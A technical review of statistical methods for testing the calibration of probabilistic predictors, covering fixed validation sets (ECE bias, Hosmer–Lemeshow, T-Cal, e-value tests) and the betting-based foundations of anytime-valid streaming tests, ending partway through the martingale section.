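# Checking the calibration of deployed predictors: fixed validation sets and streaming anytime-valid tests

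## Calibration, validation sets and the problem of repeated checking

A probabilistic predictor assigns probabilities to outcomes that are not yet known, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a 4 percent chance that a borrower will default, or a distribution over next quarter's inflation. The predictor may be a person, a statistical formula or a machine-learning model. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the frequencies of the outcomes they describe. Developers usually check it before deployment on a validation set, a fixed collection of labelled cases kept out of training. They can also keep checking after deployment, as new predictions and outcomes arrive. However, a significance test that has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when run once is far more likely to give at least one false alarm when run every day.

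### Yes/no forecasts and whole distributions

A forecaster of yes/no events is calibrated if, among the cases given probability *p*, a share *p* occur. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), explained this with rain: of the days forecast at 30 percent, 30 percent should turn out wet in the long run. Take 200 such days. If 60 of them are wet, forecast and frequency agree exactly. If 90 are wet, the observed share is 45 percent and the forecaster has been understating the risk. Doing this at every stated probability, and plotting observed share against stated probability, gives the calibration curve, which for a calibrated forecaster is the diagonal. (The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the gaps between curve and diagonal into one average.)

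Grouping cases this way does not work when the forecast is a whole distribution, say for tomorrow's temperature, because hardly any two days get the same one. The standard method is to use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is *F*(*x*), the forecast's cumulative distribution function *F* evaluated at the observed outcome *x*. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2, an outcome of 22 degrees has a PIT of 0.84, because 84 percent of the forecast's probability lies below 22. An outcome of 17 degrees has a PIT of 0.07. If the forecasts are right, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the interval.

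The shape of a histogram of PIT values also shows what is wrong with the forecasts. If the true standard deviation in the example is 4 instead of 2, about 26 percent of the values fall in the lowest tenth and another 26 percent in the highest, giving the histogram a U shape. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, list the usual patterns: a U for forecasts that are too narrow, a hump for forecasts that are too wide, and a slope for forecasts biased in one direction. For a sequence of forecasts, they require each PIT value to be uniform whatever the earlier values were, which is stricter than an even spread overall. For one-step-ahead forecasts, this makes the values independent.

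### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. One forecaster always says 30 percent. A second reads a barometer and says 10 percent on two days out of three and 70 percent on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.13 for the second. Dawid used the same case, a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency, to explain why people treat calibration as a minimum requirement and not as proof of good forecasting.

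A predictor can also sort cases perfectly and still be badly miscalibrated, for example if it assigns 60 percent to every event that happens and 40 percent to every event that does not. Something similar happens in practice. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, cites earlier findings that modern neural networks can gain classification accuracy while their calibration gets worse.

The difference between calibrated and good forecasts is harder to see when the forecasts are whole distributions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 occasions, each with a state μ drawn from a standard normal distribution and an outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal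 distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both produce flat PIT histograms. A third forecaster is wrong on every occasion, at random a little too high, a little too low or too wide, but its histogram is also almost flat. Its errors offset each other, and the long-run distribution of its PIT values departs from uniform by at most 0.0032. A flat histogram is therefore necessary for ideal forecasts but far from sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues propose looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts among those that are calibrated.

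Another way to expose the lazy forecaster is to check calibration on a subset of the cases. By Dawid's theorem, a forecaster whose probabilities are right will match the observed frequency in the long run on any subset chosen using only what was known before each outcome. The forecaster who says 30 percent every day passes on the full record but fails on days with low barometric pressure, when it rains 70 percent of the time. Calibration is therefore always relative to a set of cases, which someone has to choose.

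### Forecasts issued and outcomes seen

None of these checks requires access to the predictor's internals, as a matter of principle as well as convenience. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) introduced what statisticians now call the prequential principle (from "predictive" and "sequential"), which is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes actually seen. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) stated the principle formally and gave examples of what it rules out. For instance, one may not compare the weather on 1 July with the probability of rain that the forecaster's model would have implied for that day back in January, because nobody issued that forecast. The comparison should use the forecast issued on 30 June, which was made with everything that had happened by then.

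The principle is very useful for deployed predictors because a bank can apply it to a vendor's closed model as easily as to its own, even if the vendor retrains the model every week or a committee adjusts the numbers by hand. Nobody needs to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, which Dawid doubted had much practical meaning.

However, the principle is hard to reconcile with ordinary significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and calculating it may require the forecasts that the predictor would have issued if the outcomes had been different. Dawid and Vovk show that for many natural statistics this dependence on hypothetical forecasts fades as the record grows.

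### The two checks as procedures

To check calibration on a validation set, a developer collects labelled cases from some population, freezes the predictor, runs it on all the cases and compares the predicted probabilities with the labels, using ECE or a formal test. Because the outcomes are already known, the developer can immediately assess whether the predictor was calibrated on that population in the past.

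The operator wants to know whether the predictor is calibrated now, on the cases it is getting. To check this on a stream, the operator logs each forecast when it goes out, waits for the outcome, and updates a running statistic. The stream has no natural last case. Even a perfect monitor lags behind events, because a forecast for the next day takes a day to resolve and a loan may take years to default or be repaid.

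Farran's simulation includes both checks. He trained a neural network on 10,000 cases and measured a very good ECE of 0.01 on held-out data from the same source. He then ran the network on streams in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed after 2,500 cases. After the change, the ECE of 0.01 still held for the original population, but the network was now making predictions for a different one.

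One could treat the stream as a series of validation sets and test, say, at the end of each year. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who does this after updating a model. Halfway through the year she notices a strong bias. If she tests then, her p-value is invalid because she chose when to test by looking at the data. If she waits as planned, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year, so that the errors cancel and the full-year test misses them. Splitting the year into planned sub-periods helps only if she can guess in advance when the bias will occur.

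### False alarms, power and delay

A significance test measures the evidence against a claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is usually that the predictor is calibrated. Some monitors, including Farran's, instead test whether calibration has changed. By design, Farran's monitor does not flag a predictor that has been equally miscalibrated from the first day.

For a test that is run once, the false-alarm probability (Type I error) is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and power is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, which we treat as independent, and we reject calibration if at most 20 or at least 40 of those days are wet. If the true rate is 30 percent, we reject about 4 percent of the time. If the true rate is 40 percent, we reject about 54 percent of the time,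 so a forecaster who is off by ten points has almost an even chance of passing. Widening the acceptable range would lower both the false-alarm probability and the power.

Evaluating a test on a stream requires measuring detection delay as well as power, because an alarm that comes three years late still counts as a rejection. Detection delay is the number of outcomes between the start of a calibration failure and the alarm. If the rain rate shifts at the 500th forecast and the alarm sounds at the 640th, the delay is 140 outcomes.

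### Why a fixed-sample test cannot simply be repeated

In the simplest case, each test uses new data. If the predictor is calibrated, a test at the 5 percent level raises no false alarm with probability 0.95, so the probability of at least one false alarm in *k* independent tests is 1 − 0.95^*k*. For ten tests, this is about 40 percent.

More often, people test all the data collected so far, then add more and test again. Successive results then resemble each other, so the inflation is slower. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the classical calculations in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints part of their results, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a fuller series for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data. The middle column below is calculated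 from the formula just given, and the right-hand column shows Pocock's figures, which agree with Ludbrook's wherever they overlap.

| Tests at the 5% level | False alarm, new data each time | False alarm, accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

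Simulations cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020) give nearly the same figure for five looks, up to 14.3 percent. With yes/no outcomes, the false positive rate rises more slowly at first but still climbs. In Ludbrook's table, where the test is run after every observation, it is 5.5 percent at ten looks and 22.7 percent at a hundred. The rate starts low because a handful of yes/no results cannot be extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25 percent of the time, so a two-sided 5 percent test cannot reject before the sixth toss.

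The chance of a false alarm under repeated checking depends on which data each test uses. Farran's warning that someone who checks calibration daily at *p* < 0.05 will almost certainly see spurious alarms within a year is right if each check uses only that day's outcomes. It is too strong if each check retests the whole record, since the chance of a false alarm over 365 looks should then fall between Pocock's figures of 37 percent for 100 looks and 53 percent for 1,000. In both cases, the chance is higher than the test's nominal 5 percent.

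Why does the rate for accumulating data never level off? Write *y* for the outcome (1 or 0) and *p* for the stated probability, and let

*Z*ₙ = Σ(*y* − *p*) / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)),

with both sums over the first *n* cases. If the predictor is calibrated, *Z*ₙ is close to a standard normal variable at any large *n* fixed in advance, and exceeds 1.96 in size 5 percent of the time. For cases of similar difficulty, the values of *Z* after *m* and after *n* outcomes have correlation √(*m*/*n*). Between the 19th and 20th equal batches that is 0.97, so the 20th look adds little risk. Between 100 outcomes and 10,000 it is 0.1, and the later look is almost a new draw with its own 5 percent chance of error. A stream without an end supplies an unlimited number of such draws.

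The law of the iterated logarithm, which Dawid and Vovk include among their criteria for judging forecasts, gives the exact statement. If *V* is the sum under the square root, *Z* repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln *V*) for as long as *V* keeps growing. This boundary grows without limit but extremely slowly, from 2.3 when *V* is a million to 2.5 when *V* is a billion. A perfectly calibrated predictor will therefore eventually cross any fixed threshold, whether 1.96, 5 or 10, with probability 1.

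Clinical researchers met this problem long before anyone monitored software. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had looked at interim results. Of the 38 who reported on their stopping rules, 22 had none. They had good reasons to look, since patients may be getting the worse treatment, and looking early and often raises the chance of catching a real difference. Pocock recommends a stricter significance threshold at each look: 1.58 percent for five looks, 1.06 percent for ten and 0.75 percent for twenty. McPherson had published nearly the same threshold for ten looks, 1.07 percent, in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount the note's history in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. When Pocock reanalysed one lymphoma trial with five looks, the p-value at the last look was below 5 percent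 but not below 1.58 percent, and he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

This works for a trial with a planned end, but a deployed predictor has none, and Pocock's thresholds require the number of looks in advance. Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2023), in *Sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales*, add that such corrections quickly lose power as the number of looks grows. One can spread the 5 percent over infinitely many looks, for example by allowing 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)) at look *k*, which sums to exactly 0.05, but then the hundredth look needs a p-value below about 5 in a million. Some tightening is unavoidable. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proves that no constant significance requirement can hold in a test without an end date, although one can come arbitrarily close.

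Monitoring an open-ended stream requires a different guarantee from that of a fixed-sample test, which limits the chance of a false alarm at one chosen moment. Casgrain and colleagues define a sequential test at level α as one whose chance of *ever* rejecting a true null hypothesis, over the whole unlimited future, is at most α. Such a test is called anytime-valid because the operator may look after every outcome and stop whenever the evidence seems strong enough. These tests are usually built from e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

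## Theory: what a fixed validation set can establish

A developer who tests a validation set once, with a sample size fixed in advance, avoids the problem of repeated looks at the data and can choose almost any statistic. The choice still matters, because the most popular statistic shows a calibration error even when there is none, and every common test misses some kinds of miscalibration.

### The reliability diagram and binned ECE

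A reliability diagram is the calibration curve estimated from a finite set of cases. The developer groups cases with similar stated probabilities into bins, and each bin gives one point. Binned ECE is the average vertical gap between these points and the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) · |*ȳ*ᵦ − *p̄*ᵦ|,

where bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ of the *n* cases, *p̄*ᵦ is their average stated probability and *ȳ*ᵦ is the share in which the event occurred. Suppose 300 cases have an average forecast of 20 percent and an observed frequency of 25 percent, and 700 cases have 60 and 58 percent. The ECE is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.029. For a classifier with many classes, researchers often apply the formula to the probability of the top class only, and count the event as having occurred if that class was correct.

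The bins of a reliability diagram can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of cases. Isotonic regression avoids this choice by fitting the non-decreasing curve that lies closest to the outcomes. Its algorithm starts with each case in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with the higher forecasts has the lower observed frequency, so the data determine the bins. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration of Mean Estimates* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2025) uses this method for its reliability diagrams and adds a band showing how far a calibrated predictor's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance.

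### Why estimated ECE is too high

A perfectly calibrated predictor can have an estimated expected calibration error (ECE) well above zero, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so gaps in different bins cannot cancel. If the stated probabilities all lie close to 0.5 and 1,000 cases are sorted into 10 bins of 100, the observed frequency in each bin has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The gap in each bin is then roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which here is 0.04. The estimated ECE therefore averages 0.04 and nearly always falls between 0.02 and 0.06, although the true error is zero.

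With 1,000 cases per bin, the expected estimate falls to about 0.013. If the developer instead spreads the original 1,000 cases over 100 bins, the expected estimate rises to about 0.12.

Subtracting 0.04 from every estimate would not remove the bias, because the bias depends on the true error, which is unknown. If the true gap were 0.10 in every bin, the estimated gaps would almost always have the right sign, and the estimate would average 0.101. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports the same pattern in simulations with realistic confidence scores. The bias of every estimator compared grew as the true error shrank, so the estimates are least reliable for the best-calibrated models.

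Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned error is never larger than the true error, because forecasts that are too high and too low within one bin offset each other. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier after recalibrating it (adjusting its probabilities to fit observed frequencies). With 15 bins, its measured error on the ImageNet dataset was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses the bias from binning and the bias from limited data separately. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret when it is reported without the numbers of bins and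 cases.

Squaring each bin's gap and subtracting an estimate of the amount due to chance removes much of the upward bias. In the example, the expected amount is 0.05² = 0.0025 per bin, and it can be estimated from the outcomes. The resulting statistic averages zero for a calibrated predictor. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number itself. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds an interval around a statistic of this type, which is approximately normal in large samples. The corrected statistic still misses errors that cancel within a bin.

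ECE itself, which averages absolute gaps, has no exact correction. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that calibration error has no unbiased estimator even in the simplest setting. With one stated probability and *n* outcomes, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the true rate. The absolute gap has a kink where the true rate equals the stated probability, so it is not a polynomial and no estimator can match it in expectation at every true rate.

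Berta and colleagues propose an estimator that errs on the low side instead. They fit a recalibration curve on part of the data and use it on the remaining cases only to decide whether each forecast was too low or too high. Each of these cases contributes *y* − *p* if its forecast was judged too low and *p* − *y* if too high, and the estimate is the average of these terms. When every direction is right, the estimate's expected value is the true ECE. Wrong directions only reduce that expected value, which is zero for a calibrated predictor whatever the curve. On test problems with known errors, this was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes/no forecasts. A developer can report the result as a cautious estimate of miscalibration, but a low value may just mean that the fitted curve was poor.

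### The classical tests

An estimate of the error does not tell the developer whether chance could explain it. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a favourite in medical research, compares the expected and observed counts in each bin:

*C* = Σ [(*o*₁ − *e*₁)²/*e*₁ + (*o*₀ − *e*₀)²/*e*₀].

Here *o*₁ and *o*₀ are the numbers of cases with and without the event, and *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the numbers expected from the forecasts. If 100 forecasts average 30 percent and 40 events occur, the bin contributes 10²/30 + 10²/70 = 4.8. For a calibrated predictor, *C* is approximately a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per bin, so with ten bins the 5 percent threshold is 18.3. If the other nine bins were calibrated, they would contribute about 1 each, so the total would be about 14 and the predictor would pass despite a ten-point error in one bin.

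The result can also depend heavily on how the analyst draws the bins. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) predicted defaults among Taiwanese credit card holders in 2005, recalibrated the predictions and tested them on 6,000 other cases. They tried 80 reasonable binnings, with between 5 and 20 bins. For the same predictions and outcomes, the p-values ranged from essentially 0 to 0.91, and the test rejected calibration at the 5 percent level for about half the binnings.

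David Spiegelhalter's test of 1986 needs no bins. It compares the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with the value expected of a calibrated predictor. After some algebra the statistic becomes

*Z* = Σ(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √(Σ(1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*)),

which is approximately standard normal under calibration. The factor 1 − 2*p* is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so the test is good at finding forecasts that are too extreme or too timid. However, it can miss forecasts that are too low everywhere. Suppose half the forecasts are 20 percent and half are 80 percent, while the true rates are 30 and 90 percent. The errors are equal, the weights are +0.6 and −0.6, and the numerator averages zero however many cases there are.

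The calibration intercept and slope do catch this error. The developer fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts,

ln(*π*/(1 − *π*)) = *a* + *b* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *π* is the actual probability of the event. A calibrated predictor has intercept *a* = 0 and slope *b* = 1. In the case just described, *a* is about 0.68 and *b* about 1.10, and the positive intercept shows that the forecasts are too low. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for instance, events forecast at 90 percent happen 75 percent of the time, and events forecast at 10 percent happen 25 percent of the time. These numbers suggest a repair as well as a verdict, but they describe only errors that the fitted curve can follow.

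For forecasts of whole distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the PIT values with a uniform distribution. Its statistic is the largest difference, over all *u* between 0 and 1, between *u* and the share of PIT values at or below *u*. With *n* independent values, the 5 percent threshold is about 1.36/√*n*. If the outcomes have twice the forecast standard deviation, the long-run difference is 0.16, which is already above the threshold at 100 forecasts. But in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the forecaster who was wrong on every occasion had a difference of at most 0.0032, and the threshold does not fall that low until there are about 180,000 forecasts. Even then, the test checks only whether the PIT values are uniform overall, not whether they are uniform on particular kinds of occasion.

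### What no test can detect

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that no test can detect every kind of miscalibration, however large the sample. The proof assumes that forecasts can take any value in a range and that the gap between the true frequency and the forecast is a continuous function of the forecast, with no further restriction. Under these assumptions, for an ECE of 0.1 and any sample size, every test with a 5 percent false-alarm probability has a worst-case power of at most 5 percent, which is no better than rejecting one predictor in twenty at random.

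A fixed validation set cannot reveal calibration errors that alternate in sign over small enough ranges of forecasts. Suppose the true frequency is 0.1 above the forecast on one interval of forecasts, 0.1 below it on the next, and so on, with each interval a billionth wide. In a sample of 10,000 cases, probably no two forecasts share an interval. Neighbouring errors therefore cancel in any average, and the outcomes are practically indistinguishable from those of a calibrated predictor.

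Guaranteeing any power requires assuming that such rapid alternation does not happen. Lee and colleagues show that if the gap has a limited slope, the smallest ECE a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/5), so halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many cases. Looking for an error of one known form, such as a constant shift, would take only four times as many. When all the probabilities of a ten-class predictor are tested together, the rate is *n*^(−2/13), and halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as many cases. These rates omit constants, so they cannot be used to calculate how many cases a particular predictor needs.

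The T-Cal test achieves the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. It computes the debiased squared error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, splits the 5 percent significance level among these tests, and rejects if any of them does. In simulations with alternating errors, T-Cal became more powerful as the sample grew, but a test of intercept and slope and a test with a fixed number of bins did not.

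T-Cal's results also show that a ranking by ECE can mean little. Lee and colleagues recalibrated one image classifier by several methods and tested each version on 8,000 images. The test rejected a version with an estimated ECE of 1.69 percent but not one with 1.76 percent. Failing to reject means only that the data did not contain significant evidence against calibration. As they point out, it does not establish calibration.

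Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to change the definition of error. Suppose a predictor gives 49 percent to events that always happen and 51 percent to events that never happen, and the two kinds are equally common. Its ECE is 0.51, but moving every forecast by 0.01, to 50 percent, would make it perfectly calibrated. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the forecasts that makes a predictor perfectly calibrated. When the developer has only forecasts and outcomes, without the features of each case, the usual substitute is the lower distance, the smallest distance compatible with those data.

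One can estimate the lower distance with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of *w*(*p*)(*y* − *p*) when the weight *w* stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than *p*. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that the two quantities agree up to a constant factor. Because nearby forecasts must have similar weights, errors that alternate rapidly in sign add little to the average, which makes the statistical problem easier. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) shows that a test can detect a distance proportional to *n*^(−1/2), and gives an algorithm that runs in time nearly proportional to *n*. For binned versions of ECE, it proves that the required sample grows at least roughly as the error to the power −2.5, which matches the *n*^(−2/5) rate.

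The right error to measure depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who acts whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent would be wrong every time with the predictor just described, although its distance to calibration is only 0.01. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that such examples exist for arbitrarily small smooth calibration errors. The remedy it analyses is to add a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it. The user then acts about equally often on forecasts of 49 and 51 percent, and so is wrong about half the time, as with a forecast of 50 percent. For a user with a sharp threshold who will not add noise, ECE is the more relevant error, even though it is harder to test.

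The lower distance can also understate the true distance. The true distance is known to be at most four times the square root of the lower one, so a lower distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the true distance is at most 0.4. Gopalan and colleagues recount an earlier proof that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can always close this quadratic gap.

### What the guarantee requires

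A fixed-sample test guarantees that a predictor calibrated on some population will fail with probability at most 5 percent, although for many of the classical tests this holds only approximately and in large samples. The guarantee applies to the deployed predictor only if the validation cases are independent draws from the population it will meet in deployment. The developer must also fix the sample size without looking at the results and not have used the cases to train, tune or recalibrate the predictor.

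The population requirement is the hardest to meet, because the population can change after the validation set is collected. Farran's network still had an ECE of 0.01 on the original population after the stream had moved to another one. The set can also be unrepresentative from the start. A bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have, so its validation set leaves out many of the people a more lenient policy would accept. The cases may also not be independent. If a hospital contributes ten scans from each of 100 patients, the 1,000 scans contain less information than scans from 1,000 different patients would, and a test that treats them as independent will reject calibrated predictors too often.

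If a developer gets a p-value of 0.08, labels another batch of the same size and retests on all the data, the sample size is no longer fixed. By Pocock's figures, the false-alarm probability is then about 8 percent instead of 5. A vendor who wants the predictor to pass may be tempted to stop labelling while the sample is too small for the test to reject. This does not raise the false-alarm probability, but the pass then gives almost no evidence that the predictor is calibrated.

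Reusing the set can hide miscalibration completely. In the earlier example of 10 bins of 100 cases near 0.5, if the developer recalibrates by replacing every forecast with the observed frequency in its bin, the estimated ECE on the same cases and bins falls from 0.04 to exactly zero. But the predictor was calibrated before this change and now has an error of about 0.04, because the observed frequencies differ from the true rates by that much on average.

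Choosing among many recalibration methods by their scores on the set has a milder version of the same effect, because the best score is partly due to a method happening to fit the noise. In their ImageNet measurement, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated on 20,000 images, chose the bins on another 5,000 and measured the error on another 25,000.

Statisticians can correct for some kinds of reuse. When the Hosmer–Lemeshow test is run on the same cases used to fit a logistic model, the chi-squared distribution has two fewer degrees of freedom than on new cases, and the threshold for ten bins falls from 18.3 to 15.5. No such formula can correct for a developer trying several models, looking at the diagrams and adjusting repeatedly, because nobody knows what the developer would have done with different data.

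### What a fixed set does well

A validation set can reveal a bad predictor before anyone relies on it, whereas a monitor of live outcomes can detect failures only after they happen. Every example in the set also has a label, and the developer can pay experts to check the doubtful ones.

Because all the data is available at once, the developer can choose any statistic. To find its threshold, the developer can draw artificial outcomes using the stated probabilities, compute the statistic, and repeat this thousands of times. The simulated values show what a calibrated predictor would produce, so even the biased ECE estimate can be used as a test. In the example with 10 bins of 100, the simulated values would average 0.04, and the 5 percent threshold would be about 0.056.

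A fixed set also lets the developer estimate how large the error is, which often matters more than whether it is zero. With a million cases near 0.5, a test will usually reject a predictor that is off by 0.2 percentage points, although few users would care about an error that small. Henzi and colleagues note that critics have called the Hosmer–Lemeshow test "too powerful" for this reason. One solution is to test whether the error exceeds a tolerable amount, and Lee and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both give versions of their tests that do this.

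The developer can repeat the estimate for subgroups, such as women over 70 or loans above a certain size, and can collect extra cases where a subgroup is small. Estimates from smaller subgroups are noisier. With 100 cases, an observed frequency near 50 percent has a standard error of five percentage points. Testing ten subgroups also gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each test needs a significance threshold nearer 0.5 percent to keep the overall false alarm rate at about 5 percent.

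### E-values for a fixed set

E-values can relax one of the requirements above, the fixed sample size. Henzi and colleagues built an e-value version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test for a single fixed sample to avoid the dependence on bins, but they note that e-values also let an analyst add evidence later. For a forecast *p*, they choose an alternative probability *q* without looking at the outcome. The e-value is *q*/*p* if the event occurs and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it does not. If the forecasts are calibrated, its expected value is *p* · *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1. The product over independent cases then also has expected value 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Rejecting calibration when the product reaches 20 gives a 5 percent test for any sample size, without a chi-squared approximation.

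The test has power only if *q* tends to lie on the same side of *p* as the true probability. To choose *q*, Henzi and colleagues split the validation set at random, fit an isotonic regression on one half, and use it to set *q* for each case in the other half. They then multiply the e-values from that second half. They also pull the fitted values slightly away from 0 and 1, because a single event that the regression had given probability 0 would make the whole product zero.

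Since the result depends on the split, the test repeats the procedure with many splits and averages the products. An average of e-values is also an e-value. An analyst may not try several splits and report only the largest product, because the maximum of several e-values is generally not an e-value.

On the Taiwanese data, the original logistic model had an e-value of 7 × 10²⁸, overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. After isotonic recalibration, the e-value was 20.04, just enough to reject calibration. A smoother recalibration, averaged over 100 resampled datasets, lowered it to 6.14. These e-values are much easier to interpret than p-values ranging from 0 to 0.91.

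The e-value test is more conservative than the classical test, so it has less power to detect miscalibration. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, it rejected in at most 1 percent of runs, against 4.5 to 6.2 percent for the classical test. Most of the loss of power comes from giving up half the data and estimating *q*. When Henzi and colleagues supplied the true probabilities instead, the power was comparable to that of the classical test.

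Delong and Wüthrich extended the method from yes/no events to other outcomes, including counts and amounts of money. They call it a split likelihood-ratio test because the product compares how probable the outcomes are under the fitted curve and under the original predictions. It is an instance of universal inference, a general technique from 2020. In their simulation, an insurer predicts annual claims per driver, with true rates between 0.02 and 0.25 and an average of 0.075. The predictions are too close to the average, at only 90, 80 or 70 percent of each driver's true distance from it. The table gives the power at the 5 percent level, averaging over 1,000 splits.

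| Validation cases | 90% of true spread | 80% of true spread | 70% of true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 22% | 61% |
| 20,000 | 6% | 49% | 94% |
| 50,000 | 21% | 96% | 100% |

The classical likelihood-ratio test, with its threshold found by simulation, had a power of roughly 60 percent in the case where the split test had 21 percent. Delong and Wüthrich recommend the classical test for small samples and the split test for large ones, where it works well and needs no simulated threshold. Both tests assume that the predictions rank the drivers correctly and that the type of distribution is known.

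If the developer will only have one validation set, this is a considerable loss of power for a modest gain in convenience. The e-value test is more attractive when a second set may follow. Suppose the first set gives an e-value of 6, which is suggestive but below the 20 needed to reject calibration at the 5 percent level, so the developer collects new cases. If these give an e-value of 4, the product is 24, and the developer can reject. The test remains valid even though the decision to continue depended on the first result, because the second e-value still has expected value 1 given everything that came before. The developer can also use the whole first set to choose *q* for the second, and so doesn't need any of the new cases to fit the curve.

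Multiplying e-values does not help with the other requirements. A second set from the same old records adds evidence only about the population those records came from. If the developer recalibrates the predictor after seeing the first set, the first e-value is evidence about a predictor no longer in use, so the test of the recalibrated predictor must start again from an e-value of 1.

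## Theory: how a streaming test built from e-values works

Multiplying the e-values of two validation sets gives a valid test even if the first result prompted the developer to collect the second set. In a streaming test, each new outcome supplies its own e-value, and the operator multiplies it into a running product. The product is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the predictor. Ramdas and Wang (2024) write in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the idea is most of a century old, although the terms "e-value" and "e-process" are only a few years old.

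### A bet at fair odds

Suppose a predictor gives an event a probability of 0.8. If that is right, 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 20 cents is fair for one that pays $1 if it does not. A gambler with $1 suspects that the true probability is 0.7, so she spends 70 cents on the first kind of ticket and 30 cents on the second. If the event happens, she gets 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 dollars. If it does not, she gets 0.30/0.20 = 1.50 dollars.

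If the predictor is right, her expected payout is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so on average she neither gains nor loses. The payout is therefore an e-value, the same one that Henzi and colleagues used for a fixed validation set. Betting on *q* against a stated *p* multiplies wealth by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it does not.

One can also write the multiplier as

1 + *L*(*Y* − *p*),

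where *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and *L* is the stake. A positive stake is a bet that the stated probability is too low, a negative stake is a bet that it is too high, and *L* = 0 is no bet. If *p* is right, *Y* − *p* averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 for any stake. The gambler may not end up with negative wealth, which limits *L* to the range from −1/(1 − *p*) to 1/*p*. For *p* = 0.8, that is from −5 to 1.25. The two forms describe the same bets, with *L* = (*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Betting on 0.7 against 0.8 means a stake of −0.625.

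The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and reinvests everything in each new bet. If the predictor outputs 0.8 ten times and six events happen, her wealth is 0.875⁶ × 1.5⁴ = 2.27. If eight happen, which is the expected number at that probability, her wealth is 0.875⁸ × 1.5² = 0.77.

When the predictor is calibrated, her expected wealth after the next outcome equals her current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a martingale, and a supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is at most its current value. A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero.

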